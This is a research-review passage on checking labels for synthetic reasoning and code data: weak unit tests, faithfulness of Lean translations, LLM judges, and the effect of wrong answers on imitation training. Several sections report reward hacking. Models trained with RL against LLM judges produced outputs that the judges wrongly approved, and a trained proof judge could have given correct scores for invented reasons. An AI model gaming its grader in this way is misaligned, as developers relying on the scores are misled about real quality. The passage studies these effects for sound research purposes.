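Programming tasks need a different kind of label, because many programs can solve the same task. The usual label is a set of unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output it should produce. Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the ways to share any number of identical sweets among any number of children, again with at least one each. One test uses five sweets and one child, and another uses three sweets and three children. The right output is 1 in both cases, so these tests are weak because a function that always returns 1 passes them. If the test writer expects 66 for ten sweets and three children, the test is faulty. It fails every correct function and passes any function that makes the same mistake.

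Weak tests are common even in well-known collections. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, has three tests per problem, while its extended version, MBPP+, has roughly a hundred. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that false passes from such tests persist on the same tasks and always favour wrong code, unlike random label noise. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took programs that had passed the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a widely used coding benchmark, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

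When a model generates the task, it usually writes the tests too. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, had programming experts review 300 Python items from such a pipeline. The experts judged only 21% of the test sets to be correct and complete, and another 53.6% to be correct but incomplete. The experts also wrote their own tests, and 49% of the programs that had failed the model's tests passed the ones written by the junior experts.

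The model's tests and the experts' tests hardly agreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, while junior and senior experts reached 0.77 with each other. If the kappa and the 49% refer to the same expert tests, only about 57% of the programs that passed the model's tests also passed the experts' tests, barely more than among programs that failed the model's tests. The experts' tests may have been too strict, since the experts were instructed to cover error handling, which a task doesn't always require. Even so, passing the model's simple tests was very weak evidence that a program was right.

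Adding more tests of the same quality doesn't solve the problem, because one faulty test is enough to reject a correct program. If each test independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, four tests reject 34% of correct programs. If the chance is 25%, as it might be for a difficult task, they reject 68%. This may be why Gureja and colleagues found that requiring programs to pass more tests removed a disproportionate number of hard problems.

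### Better tests, if someone has already solved the problem

In competitive programming, a wrong program often works on ordinary inputs and fails only on unusual or very large ones. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, give the example of adding up the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A program that walks each path separately is fast enough on random trees, which are shallow, but far too slow on a tree that is one long chain. A language model can't easily type out a chain of 100,000 points as a test input, but it can write a short program that generates one.

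To build HardTests, a set of 26,600 problems with tests, researchers had GPT-4o write ten small inputs for each problem, then write programs that generate others, including some meant to break typical wrong solutions. Another program by GPT-4o discarded inputs that violated the rules of the problem. To get the expected outputs, the researchers ran up to eight solutions written by people and required two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The process cost about $0.23 per problem.

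He and colleagues then compared their tests with those of two earlier collections, TACO and CodeContests, treating the contest sites' verdicts as correct. On average, their tests improved both precision (the share of passing programs that are right) and recall (the share of right programs that pass) by about 11 percentage points. On harder problems, precision rose by as much as 40 points. The table shows the tests' precision on programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model.

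| Tests | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 96.4% | 76.0% | 53.8% | 17.8% |
| Only inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly | 88.3% | 44.4% | 29.0% | 8.0% |
| All HardTests inputs | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.9% |

On the hardest problems, only 8% of the small model's programs that passed the directly written inputs were correct. The model rarely solves such problems, so even a low rate of false acceptance lets through more wrong programs than correct ones. GPT-4o solves more of them, and 82.4% of its programs that passed the full set of tests were correct. On programs written by people, these tests were slightly less precise than TACO's (79.1% against 81.5%), but they accepted more of the correct programs.

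Ye, Liu and colleagues use a similar method in *Themis*. They first have a model turn a problem's limits into a program that can reject tests that break them, such as one that shares sweets among zero children. Their tests caught about 93% of the wrong programs that other models had written for the purpose. They too take the expected outputs from existing solutions.

That dependence limits both methods. Contest problems usually come with correct programs written by people, but problems newly invented by a model do not, so models have to produce the expected outputs too. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a human audit of 150 tasks written entirely by models, with expected outputs set by a vote among the models' programs. The auditors found that 90.0% of the tasks were well defined, 87.3% had a correct reference solution and 87.3% had correct test outputs. Nearly all the wrong outputs came from tests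 whose expected output was empty, which a simple program could then remove, but the wrong solutions are harder to find.

*Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model's tests identify a correct program when the model must also work out the expected outputs. For each problem in MBPP+ and the extended version of HumanEval, the researchers collected five programs of different quality, one of which was always correct. Various models then wrote ten tests per problem without seeing the programs, and the researchers checked whether the correct program passed the most tests. With o3-mini's tests, it did so on 88.2% of the HumanEval problems and 79.9% of the MBPP ones. The best reward models, which score a program by reading it instead of running it, ranked the correct program first on 77.4% and 75.1%.

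Newer models probably write better tests, but ranking five programs is also easier than labelling new data. With new data, there may be no correct program among the candidates, and the least faulty one would still rank first. Ficek and colleagues also found that the tests became clearly worse when a model first saw a program that might be wrong. The model tended to write tests that fitted the program, even when its instructions warned against this. A model should therefore write tests from the task description alone, at least when the only solutions available are unchecked.

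### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Proof checkers offer a stronger guarantee than tests, because a proof covers every case. In Lean, the most widely used one in this field, a theorem and its proof are both code, and a small trusted program checks each step. If the proof passes, the theorem is true as written. But if a model translated the theorem from ordinary language, the theorem may not match the original question.

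*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. One Lean version omits the condition that the set is non-empty. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, though it is false for the empty set. A prover can't prove a false statement, so this error would lose an item but would not produce a wrong label. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. For example, if the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows, and Lean will correctly accept the proof.

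Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often Lean accepts mistranslated statements. GPT-5.2, with tools for searching Lean's library and reading Lean's error messages, translated 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 198 of the translations (87.2%) as well formed, but two LLM judges accepted only 131 of them (57.7% of the original 227) as faithful to the text. Three human reviewers examined the 67 that the judges had rejected, and the majority confirmed 54 as translation errors. At least 27% of the well-formed statements were therefore wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* reports a lower rate, 19%, from a pilot study of graduate-level analysis.

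In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 without tools produced 54 well-formed statements, of which the judges accepted 45. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127. The error messages added 82 statements that the judges accepted and 67 that they did not.

Stronger models make far fewer of these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same statements without tools, and about 95% of the results were well formed. GPT-5.2, now the judge, rejected 54 of them, but a closer review by two newer models found only 4 translation errors. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes, and some came from defective textbook statements. These errors amount to 0.5% of the well-formed statements for GPT-6 Astra and 1.4% for Opus 5.5. The true rates may be higher, because nobody reviewed the statements the judge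 accepted and both models may have seen these textbooks in training, but the drop from 27% is still large.

If a trusted formal version already exists, Lean can do part of the checking by proving that the new statement is equivalent to it. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) notes that this method rejects some correct statements because they use a different formulation. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 183 pairs of statements that the judges had accepted as translations of the same text, and the automatic prover established equivalence for 113. A newly invented question has no trusted formal version, so the sentence and the code still have to be read side by side. In a large dataset, another language model usually does this.

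## How reliable is a language model as a judge of correctness?

An LLM judge's reliability depends on whether it is given the correct answer. If it has the label for the sweets problem, 36, it only has to recognise that number in another form, such as the binomial coefficient C(9, 2). Without the label, it in effect has to solve the problem itself. Developers call both tasks verification, but a model that does the first well may do the second poorly.

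### Recognising a right answer in another form

A rule-based comparator has to find the final answer in a response, parse it and compare it with the label, and a correct answer can fail at any of these steps. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from physics. The label for a particle's path is y = (2/3)x − 20/3, and a model answered x = (3/2)y + 10. Both equations describe the same line, but a rule that compares only the right-hand sides would reject the answer. A programmer could add a rule for rearranged equations, but would then need others for converted units and for chemical names, since "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" are the same substance.

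*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that common rule-based comparators for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one because of its format. The problem got worse as the solver got stronger.

Testing for equality can also give the wrong verdict. Suppose a question asks for (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to be simplified, and the label is x + 1. A response that copies the original expression equals the label wherever both are defined, so an algebra system may accept it. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes this case in a list of more than 30 recurring patterns that comparators have to handle. An unsimplified answer is wrong if the question asks for simplification, but is usually fine otherwise. A comparator therefore sometimes needs the question as well as the label, and a language model can read both.

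To test how well models judge correctness, Liu and colleagues collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. Three Qwen2.5 models compared each response with its label, and the researchers dropped those on which all three agreed. They gave the rest to DeepSeek-V3 with several prompts. Human annotators received the responses that still had conflicting verdicts. The resulting test, VerifierBench, has 2,817 responses. About 7% are invalid, for example because the response breaks off or the label is incomplete.

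GPT-4.1 gave the right verdict on 81.1% of these responses, averaged over four subject areas, and DeepSeek-V3 on 79.1%. In mathematics, their accuracy was only 66.6% and 69.4%, respectively. CompassVerifier, a group of models that the researchers fine-tuned as comparators, averaged between 85.0% and 90.8% depending on size. We can infer little from these figures about ordinary grading, because the selection removed the easy cases. The general models also had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and CompassVerifier had trained on data from the same pipeline.

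Most of the disputed responses were wrong, which the researchers take as a sign that LLM judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. With formulas, though, rejecting right answers seems to be the more common error. The test has 343 responses to questions whose label is a formula. The published scores imply that CompassVerifier's largest model correctly accepted about 86 of them and GPT-4.1 about 16, so GPT-4.1 rejected at least four out of five of the right formulas. An algebra system can easily handle many of these comparisons if it can parse both formulas.

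Li and colleagues built their test from 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, answered them with responses averaging 4,553 tokens, and experts decided whether each response agreed with the reference answer. The table shows the mathematics results when the comparator read the whole response and could write up to 4,000 tokens before its verdict. The first three models were trained as comparators, and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the two before it and the share of mathematics answers that were right, which the published percentages imply was about 36%.

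| Comparator | Correct verdicts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 81.6% | 55.8% | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 76.2% | 81.2% | 27% |
| general-verifier | 68.8% | 88.1% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.9% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.4% | 80.1% | 12% |

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised comparators are strict and general models lenient. That fits the xVerify models, which accepted only 54–65% of the right mathematics answers, but the other two specialised models accepted more wrong answers than either general model in the table. The number of correct verdicts also doesn't show what share of the accepted answers are right, which matters for training data. Qwen3-14B has the most correct verdicts, but about 80% of the answers it accepted were right, against 89% for xVerify-8B. However, xVerify-8B is so strict that it discards 44% of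 the right answers.

High scores in physics are less impressive than they look because about 88% of the answers were right, so a comparator that accepted every answer would have scored about 88%.

A judge's prompt can matter as much as its size. On another set of difficult answers, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right verdict 78.5% of the time with the prompt from *CompassVerifier* and less than 64% with the set's own prompt.

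The same team also used comparators to set rewards when training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems. The untrained model scored 34.1% on MATH-500. Training raised the score to 63.1% with the widely used rule-based comparator Math-Verify, 81.2% with Qwen3-14B and 83.3% with the largest CompassVerifier model. Some of the model-based comparators' large apparent advantage may come from how the experiment scored answers. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.6% on MATH-500 for the same untrained model, which is higher than the 63.1% it scored here after training with Math-Verify. Much of what the model learned may have been how to present an answer so that the grader could read it.

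### Judging a proof with no answer key

A comparator can't check a proof because there is no final answer to match, so the judge has to read the argument and decide whether each step follows. Even a small rate of unfounded objections adds up in a long argument. If a judge objects to 1% of sound steps, it will reject about 18% of sound proofs that have 20 steps.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a language model to judge mathematical proofs. It reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any flaws, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. Experts had scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and training gave the judge a higher reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

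This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof about the sweets forgets that each child must get one, and an expert gives it 0. A judge that also gives it 0, but complains about an arithmetic error that isn't there, earns the full reward. A judge trained this way could learn to give accurate scores for invented reasons. The team therefore trained a second model to read the judge's analysis and check whether the flaws it described were real and justified the score. The judge's reward became

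$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \bigl(1 - |s - s'|\bigr) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where R_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout, and R_meta is the second model's rating of the analysis. The invented arithmetic error now earns little or nothing. The average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores, although the second model supplied those ratings as well.

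The trained judge then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its proofs became harder to score, and the team gradually replaced the experts with repeated sampling. The judge analyses each new proof many times, and the second check examines every analysis that reports a flaw. If enough analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score, and if no reported flaw survives, it gets a 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

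The second check examines only reported flaws, so it protects only against false rejection. If the judge misses a flaw, the only protection is that another sample may find it, but samples from one model tend to miss the same flaws. A label of 1 therefore means that the judge found no flaw in many attempts, which is weaker than a proof checker's guarantee that every step is valid.

### How good are current models at finding errors?

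Models have become much better at judging correctness. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduced CRED, a benchmark that measures how many planted errors a model finds in economics papers evaluating public policies. Eighteen months before the study, early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell to about a ninetieth of what it had been a year earlier.

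A judge that finds 99% of errors has a false acceptance rate of 1%, at least for errors like those in the test. That would be enough to clean up a very poor dataset. If 400 of 1,000 candidate labels were wrong, the judge would flag 396 and accept 4.

The 99% doesn't show how many correct labels the judge also flags. A judge that flagged everything would find 100% of errors. The relevant measure here is precision in detecting errors, the share of flags that point to a real mistake, rather than label precision. If 80% of the flags are justified, the judge also discards 99 correct labels, leaving 501 correct and 4 wrong. If only half are justified, it discards 396 correct labels, leaving 204 correct and 4 wrong. Label precision is at least 98% in both cases, but the yield falls from about 51% to 21%. If the false alarms are mainly on difficult questions, the dataset will also become too easy.

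Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested precision on an older model, Codex 5.5, so the number of false alarms accompanying the 99% is unknown. False alarms also make up a larger share of flags when the data is cleaner. If 1% of labels are wrong, and a judge flags 99% of those and 5% of the correct ones, only about one flag in six is justified. Similarly, when GPT-5.2 judged the newer models' Lean translations, few of its rejections turned out to be translation errors.

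A bigger uncertainty is whether planted errors resemble the ones in synthetic reasoning data. Changing a number in a finished paper often creates a contradiction with another table or paragraph, which a careful reader can find without knowing the true value. A model that misreads a question usually produces a trace that agrees with its answer. The program that counts 66 ways to share the sweets, for example, contains no contradiction, so the judge has to detect that it ignores a condition. Judges tend to be worst at detecting the mistakes that they and related models make.

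The tests on real errors are older or measure something else. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collects 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model tested at the time found more than about 21% of them. That isn't far below the 30% that early reasoning models achieved on CRED, and it doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would do. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker, based on GPT-5, that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported, which measures its precision on real errors but not how many it missed.

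On CRED, models still find a smaller share of the errors when a paper has several. This is a problem for someone correcting the paper, but it matters less for labelling, because a dataset builder needs to find only one error to reject a trace. The models' stated confidence is a bigger concern, because it is too poorly calibrated for a team to decide which verdicts to trust and which to send to experts.

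The evidence supports using a strong current model to screen labels that no program can check, particularly when the solver is much weaker, but not assuming that it will catch 99% of the wrong labels. To estimate the share it catches, a team would need to run the judge on wrong answers that the team's own solver gave to questions of the same kind with known answers.

### What happens when a model trains against a judge

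All these tests use a fixed set of responses. In reinforcement learning, the responses change in whatever way raises the reward, so a judge's rare mistakes can become common. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used general requests, such as writing tasks, with responses scored from 0 to 9 for quality, so the experiment measures preferences more than correctness. It still shows how much a judge's performance on a fixed test can mislead.

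The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three small models with GRPO for up to 1,200 updates, using one of the judges to set the reward, and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b.

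The judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed test, but they produced very different results when used for training. On a scale where 100 is complete agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, or 89.7 with a list of criteria for each request. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Models trained with judges that didn't reason earned nearly the maximum reward, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and adding the criteria didn't prevent it. Models trained with reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b.

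When the team read the responses, they found that training had produced outputs that the judges wrongly approved. The scores alone would have suggested success. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training, also approved these outputs. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge, it preferred an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's output to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This ranked the small Llama above Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

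The reasoning judges may have succeeded by imitating gpt-oss-120b more closely, including its faults. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, those judges led to the same decline as judges that didn't reason. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that reasoning alone makes a judge safe to train against. It also shows that a judge not used in training can share the weakness exploited during training, although the judge here, GPT-4.1, and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI.

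Huang, Zeng and colleagues saw the same problem in mathematics, even with judges that only compare answers with a label, a narrower task in which mistakes should be easier to find and correct. Some of these judges were more accurate than rules on a fixed test. During reinforcement learning, however, the model being trained came to produce responses that they wrongly accepted, and the rewards rose without a matching rise in accuracy. A rule that rejects too many right answers may slow learning, but it gives the model fewer false rewards to exploit.

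A judge's error rate therefore depends on how the dataset builder uses it. If the judge filters a finished set of answers once, it is exposed only to the mistakes the solver made. But when its approval is also a reward, as it is for the setter in VHG's version for general mathematics, training will favour mistakes that the judge misses. Its error rate before training is then a poor guide to its error rate afterwards, and only a check that was not part of the reward can reveal the difference.

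### A judge that trains inside the loop

One response is to keep training the judge as the other models change. Chu and colleagues do this with a setter, a solver and a judge that take turns. The judge is a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. A higher score increases the solver's reward and reduces the setter's. The researchers keep the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most, much as R-Zero keeps questions that the solver answers inconsistently.

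The judge needs training data that doesn't depend on its own scores, or it would only reinforce its existing opinions. Chu and colleagues create pairs of responses in which one ought to be better because of how they produced it. In one kind of pair, the solver and the setter both answer the setter's question, and the solver's response counts as better because only the solver has trained to answer. In the other, the setter splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the setter combines the results. This combined response counts as better than the solver's direct response. For each pair, the judge learns by reducing

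$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\bigl(J(x, y^+) - J(x, y^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where J is the judge's score, x is the task, y⁺ is the supposedly better response and y⁻ the other one. If the judge scores them 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores them the other way round, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the expected order.

If the expected ranking of two responses is wrong, training pushes the judge in the wrong direction. Differentiating a function produces an integral with a known answer, but splitting a task into parts doesn't guarantee a better response. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses in each pair, showing them in both orders and leaving out ties. In the first round, it ranked the solver's response above the setter's 87.9% of the time, but ranked the combined response above the direct one only 21.1%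 of the time. Over ten rounds, the rate for the solver's response fell to about 66% as the questions became harder for both models, while the rate for the combined response rose to between 70% and 80%.

If both kinds of pair were equally common, about 55% of the judge's training labels were right in the first round, barely better than chance, and about 70% were right by the end. These figures depend on another LLM judge, but they suggest that the labels improved overall, whereas R-Zero's labels got worse.

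The solver kept improving for all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on tests with checkable answers rose from 44.9 to 54.4, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero. But the judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on a large collection of preferences, while R-Zero had no such starting point. With this judge left unchanged throughout, the solver still reached 52.7. The starting judge and the rest of the method therefore account for more than four fifths of the gain, and retraining the judge accounts for the rest.

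Retraining the judge mattered more for open-ended tasks, where the average score rose from 9.6 to 16.4 with the unchanged judge and to 20.8 with the retrained one. LLM judges also score those tests, which include Arena-Hard, so the higher scores could reflect the kind of false approval that the Meta and Yale team found by reading the responses.

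## Do wrong answers matter when a model imitates the solutions?

Every check described so far throws away data, takes effort or lets some errors through, so a check is worth using only if wrong labels make the trained model worse. In imitation training, labels are used to choose which traces the model copies. In several large experiments, models trained on unfiltered traces did about as well as models trained only on traces with approved answers.

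### Filters that made no difference

Guha, Marten and colleagues (*Open Thoughts*, 2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best recipe for a reasoning dataset. In most of them, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 questions with traces, then averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science. To compare answer filters, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied each filter separately, and trained on 31,600 of the answers that passed. They also trained separately on a random half of the answers and on all 63,200.

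| Answers kept | Mathematics data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| A random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Matching the majority vote | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Judged correct by a GPT model | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| Chosen by a simple text classifier | 40.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
| Shortest | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Longest | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| Without non-English text | 41.1 | 40.6 | 37.4 |
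| Without long paragraphs | 38.0 | 30.3 | 35.9 |

The scores have standard errors of about half a point. In mathematics and science, the two filters for correctness (the majority vote and the GPT judge) scored slightly below the random half. In code they scored 1.5 and 0.9 points above it, and the text classifier scored 2.5 points above it.

Guha and colleagues conclude that no filter gave a significant gain, but they compare the filters with training on all the answers, which uses twice as much data. That comparison makes sense for a team that already has the answers and can use the rejected ones just by training for longer. It doesn't show that the rejected answers were as good as the accepted ones.

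They also filtered programs using unit tests written by GPT-4o-mini. A model trained on 16,000 examples whose Python programs all passed these tests scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, against 38.5 for a model trained on 16,000 random examples. The tests in the expert audit by Gureja and colleagues barely distinguished right programs from wrong ones. If the GPT-4o-mini tests were as weak, this comparison provides little evidence about whether correctness matters.

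An earlier dataset from the same project, OpenThoughts-114K, did use verification. Verification lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student (the model that copies the traces) from 45.0 to 41.9, but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 62.1 to 64.5. Verification shrinks a dataset, which may have hurt the smaller model. The larger model may have had less to learn from the general form of the traces and so been more sensitive to their errors, though two models are too few to establish this.

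The kind of verification also mattered. When an LLM judge checked the mathematics answers, 114,000 items remained, and the model trained on them scored 44.0% on AIME 2025. With the rule-based comparator Math-Verify, 83,000 items remained, and the model trained on those scored 22.7%. AIME is a small test, but the Math-Verify model also scored lower on MATH-500, at 82.2% compared with 89.0%. Math-Verify probably discarded many good traces because of their format.

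Choosing the questions made a bigger difference than filtering the answers. Keeping the mathematics questions that GPT-4.1-mini answered at the greatest length raised the average score from 35.2 to 41.9. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the final dataset, which had 1.2 million items and no answer filter, scored 53% on AIME 2025, then the best result for a model of that size trained on open data.

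### Adding wrong solutions on purpose

Toshniwal, Du and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) had already found a similar tolerance for wrong solutions in *OpenMathInstruct-2*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on solutions that the much larger Llama-3.1-405B wrote for competition problems with known answers, and set the share of wrong solutions at 10%, 20%, 40% or 80%. When the training set had at least 256,000 solutions, up to 20% wrong ones did little or no harm. When they instead paired correct solutions with unrelated questions, the model still performed well with 40% of the pairs mismatched.

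They also tried to remove solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. An LLM judge and a reward model flagged between 6% and 12% of 128,000 solutions. In a manual check of 20 flagged solutions, about 60% were faulty. Removing the flagged solutions left accuracy between 43.0% and 43.8%, compared with 43.6% for the unfiltered set.

A newer experiment tested training data in which every answer was wrong. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 competition problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. They fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on either the correct traces or the wrong ones. On five mathematics tests, the models trained only on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the original models. Average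 scores on science, coding and general knowledge were also close, usually within about a point.

There were 16% more wrong traces than correct ones, and the wrong traces came disproportionately from the harder problems. Both differences may have made up for some of the damage from the errors.

The fewer correct traces there were, the more it helped to add wrong ones. A small Qwen model trained on 512 correct traces averaged 20.4%, and adding five wrong traces for every correct one raised this to 26.4%.

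### Most of a wrong solution can be right

Imitation training adjusts the model to reduce

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where x is the question, y_t is token number t of the trace, and p_θ is the probability that the model gives to that token after everything before it. Each token contributes one term. The traces in the experiment with wrong answers averaged 1,337 tokens, so a final answer of three tokens contributes about 0.2% of the terms.

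Suppose a trace for the sweets problem overlooks the condition that each child gets at least one. It counts the splits as 12 × 11 / 2 and answers 66. The label is wrong, but the counting method and the arithmetic are sound, and a model that copies them learns something useful. Similarly, when a correct solution is attached to an unrelated question, each step still follows from the last. The label matters much more in RLVR, because it sets the reward for the entire response.

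Yu and colleagues argue that the student mainly learns how to reason at length, using knowledge it already has. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on traces with wrong answers, then tested it on the same questions. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, nearly as high as the 36.4% it reached after training on correct traces. Had it memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on traces for 444 problems that it could already solve almost every time, and it improved about as much as with 3,000 random problems.

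*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that a weaker model can learn more from a stronger model's traces with wrong final answers than from correct solutions written by people. It gives two reasons: many of the intermediate steps are correct, and the text is closer to what the weaker model would generate.

### What a filter removes besides errors

Filtering out wrong answers can still make the dataset worse, because it removes more traces from hard questions than from easy ones. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the teacher gets 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. A perfect filter keeps 95 traces for every 100 easy questions and 40 for every 100 hard ones, so the share of hard questions falls from 50% to 30%.

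Real filters also remove some kinds of trace more than others. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares 1,000 traces with the 421 that reached the right answer. Trace lengths had a standard deviation of about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 among the correct ones, because filtering had removed many long explorations of difficult problems.

Toshniwal and colleagues found that the trained model scored lower when they required more agreement among solutions to newly written questions. They labelled each question by majority vote over 32 solutions. With no minimum number of votes, they had 381,000 solutions and the model scored 50.1%. Requiring at least 24 votes left 160,000 solutions, and the model scored 42.0%. Some of this drop must come from having less data, but the questions with strong agreement are also likely to be the easiest.

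It is unclear how much the loss of variety matters. In the same study, cutting the number of different questions from 6,500 to 1,000 lowered the score by more than 10 points, even with the total number of solutions fixed. But Yu and colleagues found that 500 questions with many traces each worked as well as 16,000 with a few each.

Gureja and colleagues measured the effect of difficulty more directly in coding experiments. They fine-tuned Cohere's Command 7B on 70,000 model-written programs plus a fixed set of public code. With 40% hard problems and 20% easy ones, the model scored 6 points higher than with the proportions reversed. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one added 3 points, but requiring three or four, which removed more of the hard problems, lowered the score again.

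Accepting programs that passed 60–80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring a perfect score, but this depended on the quality of the tests. On LBPP, a difficult coding benchmark, lowering the requirement to 70% reduced the score by half a point when a model had written the tests from the problem description alone. It raised the score by a point when the model had also seen a candidate program and some initial tests, and had tried to cover cases those tests missed. A lower requirement readmits correct programs that failed a faulty test, but if the tests are too easy, it mostly admits incorrect ones.

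Better tests helped even when programs had to pass all of them. Tests written with a candidate program in view raised the average score by 3 points over the simple ones. Tests designed so that at least one of several candidate programs would fail added another point. Drawing tests from three models instead of one gave mixed results, with a gain of 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java, a loss of 1 in Python, and almost no change in JavaScript. Letting GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose the correct program without running it produced models about as good as the better tests did, even though each judge's selection overlapped with that of the tests by only about a third.

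*OpenMMReasoner* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering traces by length lowered a model's average score on image-based reasoning from 55.2 to 54.2, and filtering by difficulty lowered it to 51.3. Every trace had already passed a rule-based check and an LLM judge, so the experiment is evidence against extra filtering but not against checking answers.

### Errors that a model does learn

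Gureja and colleagues separated correctness from difficulty by training models on either better or worse solutions to the same problems, using about 41,000 samples. The better solutions passed 85% of their tests on average, and the worse ones 5%. Models trained on the better solutions scored 3 points higher, which is the main reason Gureja and colleagues give for keeping some verification. Across their experiments, correct solutions helped less than a favourable mix of problems did, so a strict filter that removes hard problems can lose as much as it gains.

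In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (November 2026), Misra, Vinod and Dai found much greater damage. They took correct solutions to GSM8K's school maths problems, changed one equation in each, and recalculated everything after it. They used six kinds of error, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 361 versions of the data. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. As the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%, average accuracy fell from 43.61% to 13.80%, and in the worst version it was almost zero.

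Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last. The most harmful data combined correct reasoning with a wrong final answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few wrong tokens hardly matter. This result probably arose because each version of the data contained only one kind of error, always in the first or the last equation. If every solution reaches 18 and then reports some other number, the model can learn not to report what it has calculated. A teacher's natural wrong answers are more varied, so they give the model less of a pattern to copy. The student was also much smaller than most students in the other experiments, and its training solutions were only a few lines long.

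Later reinforcement learning with correct labels undid nearly all of this damage. Misra and colleagues found that accuracy returned to about 60% however corrupted the imitation data had been, and never ended more than 1.83 points below that of the model that started from clean data. Starting from eight three-line examples with false sums gave 69.30% accuracy, compared with 35.00% for reinforcement learning alone. The imitation stage therefore mainly taught this model the format of an answer.

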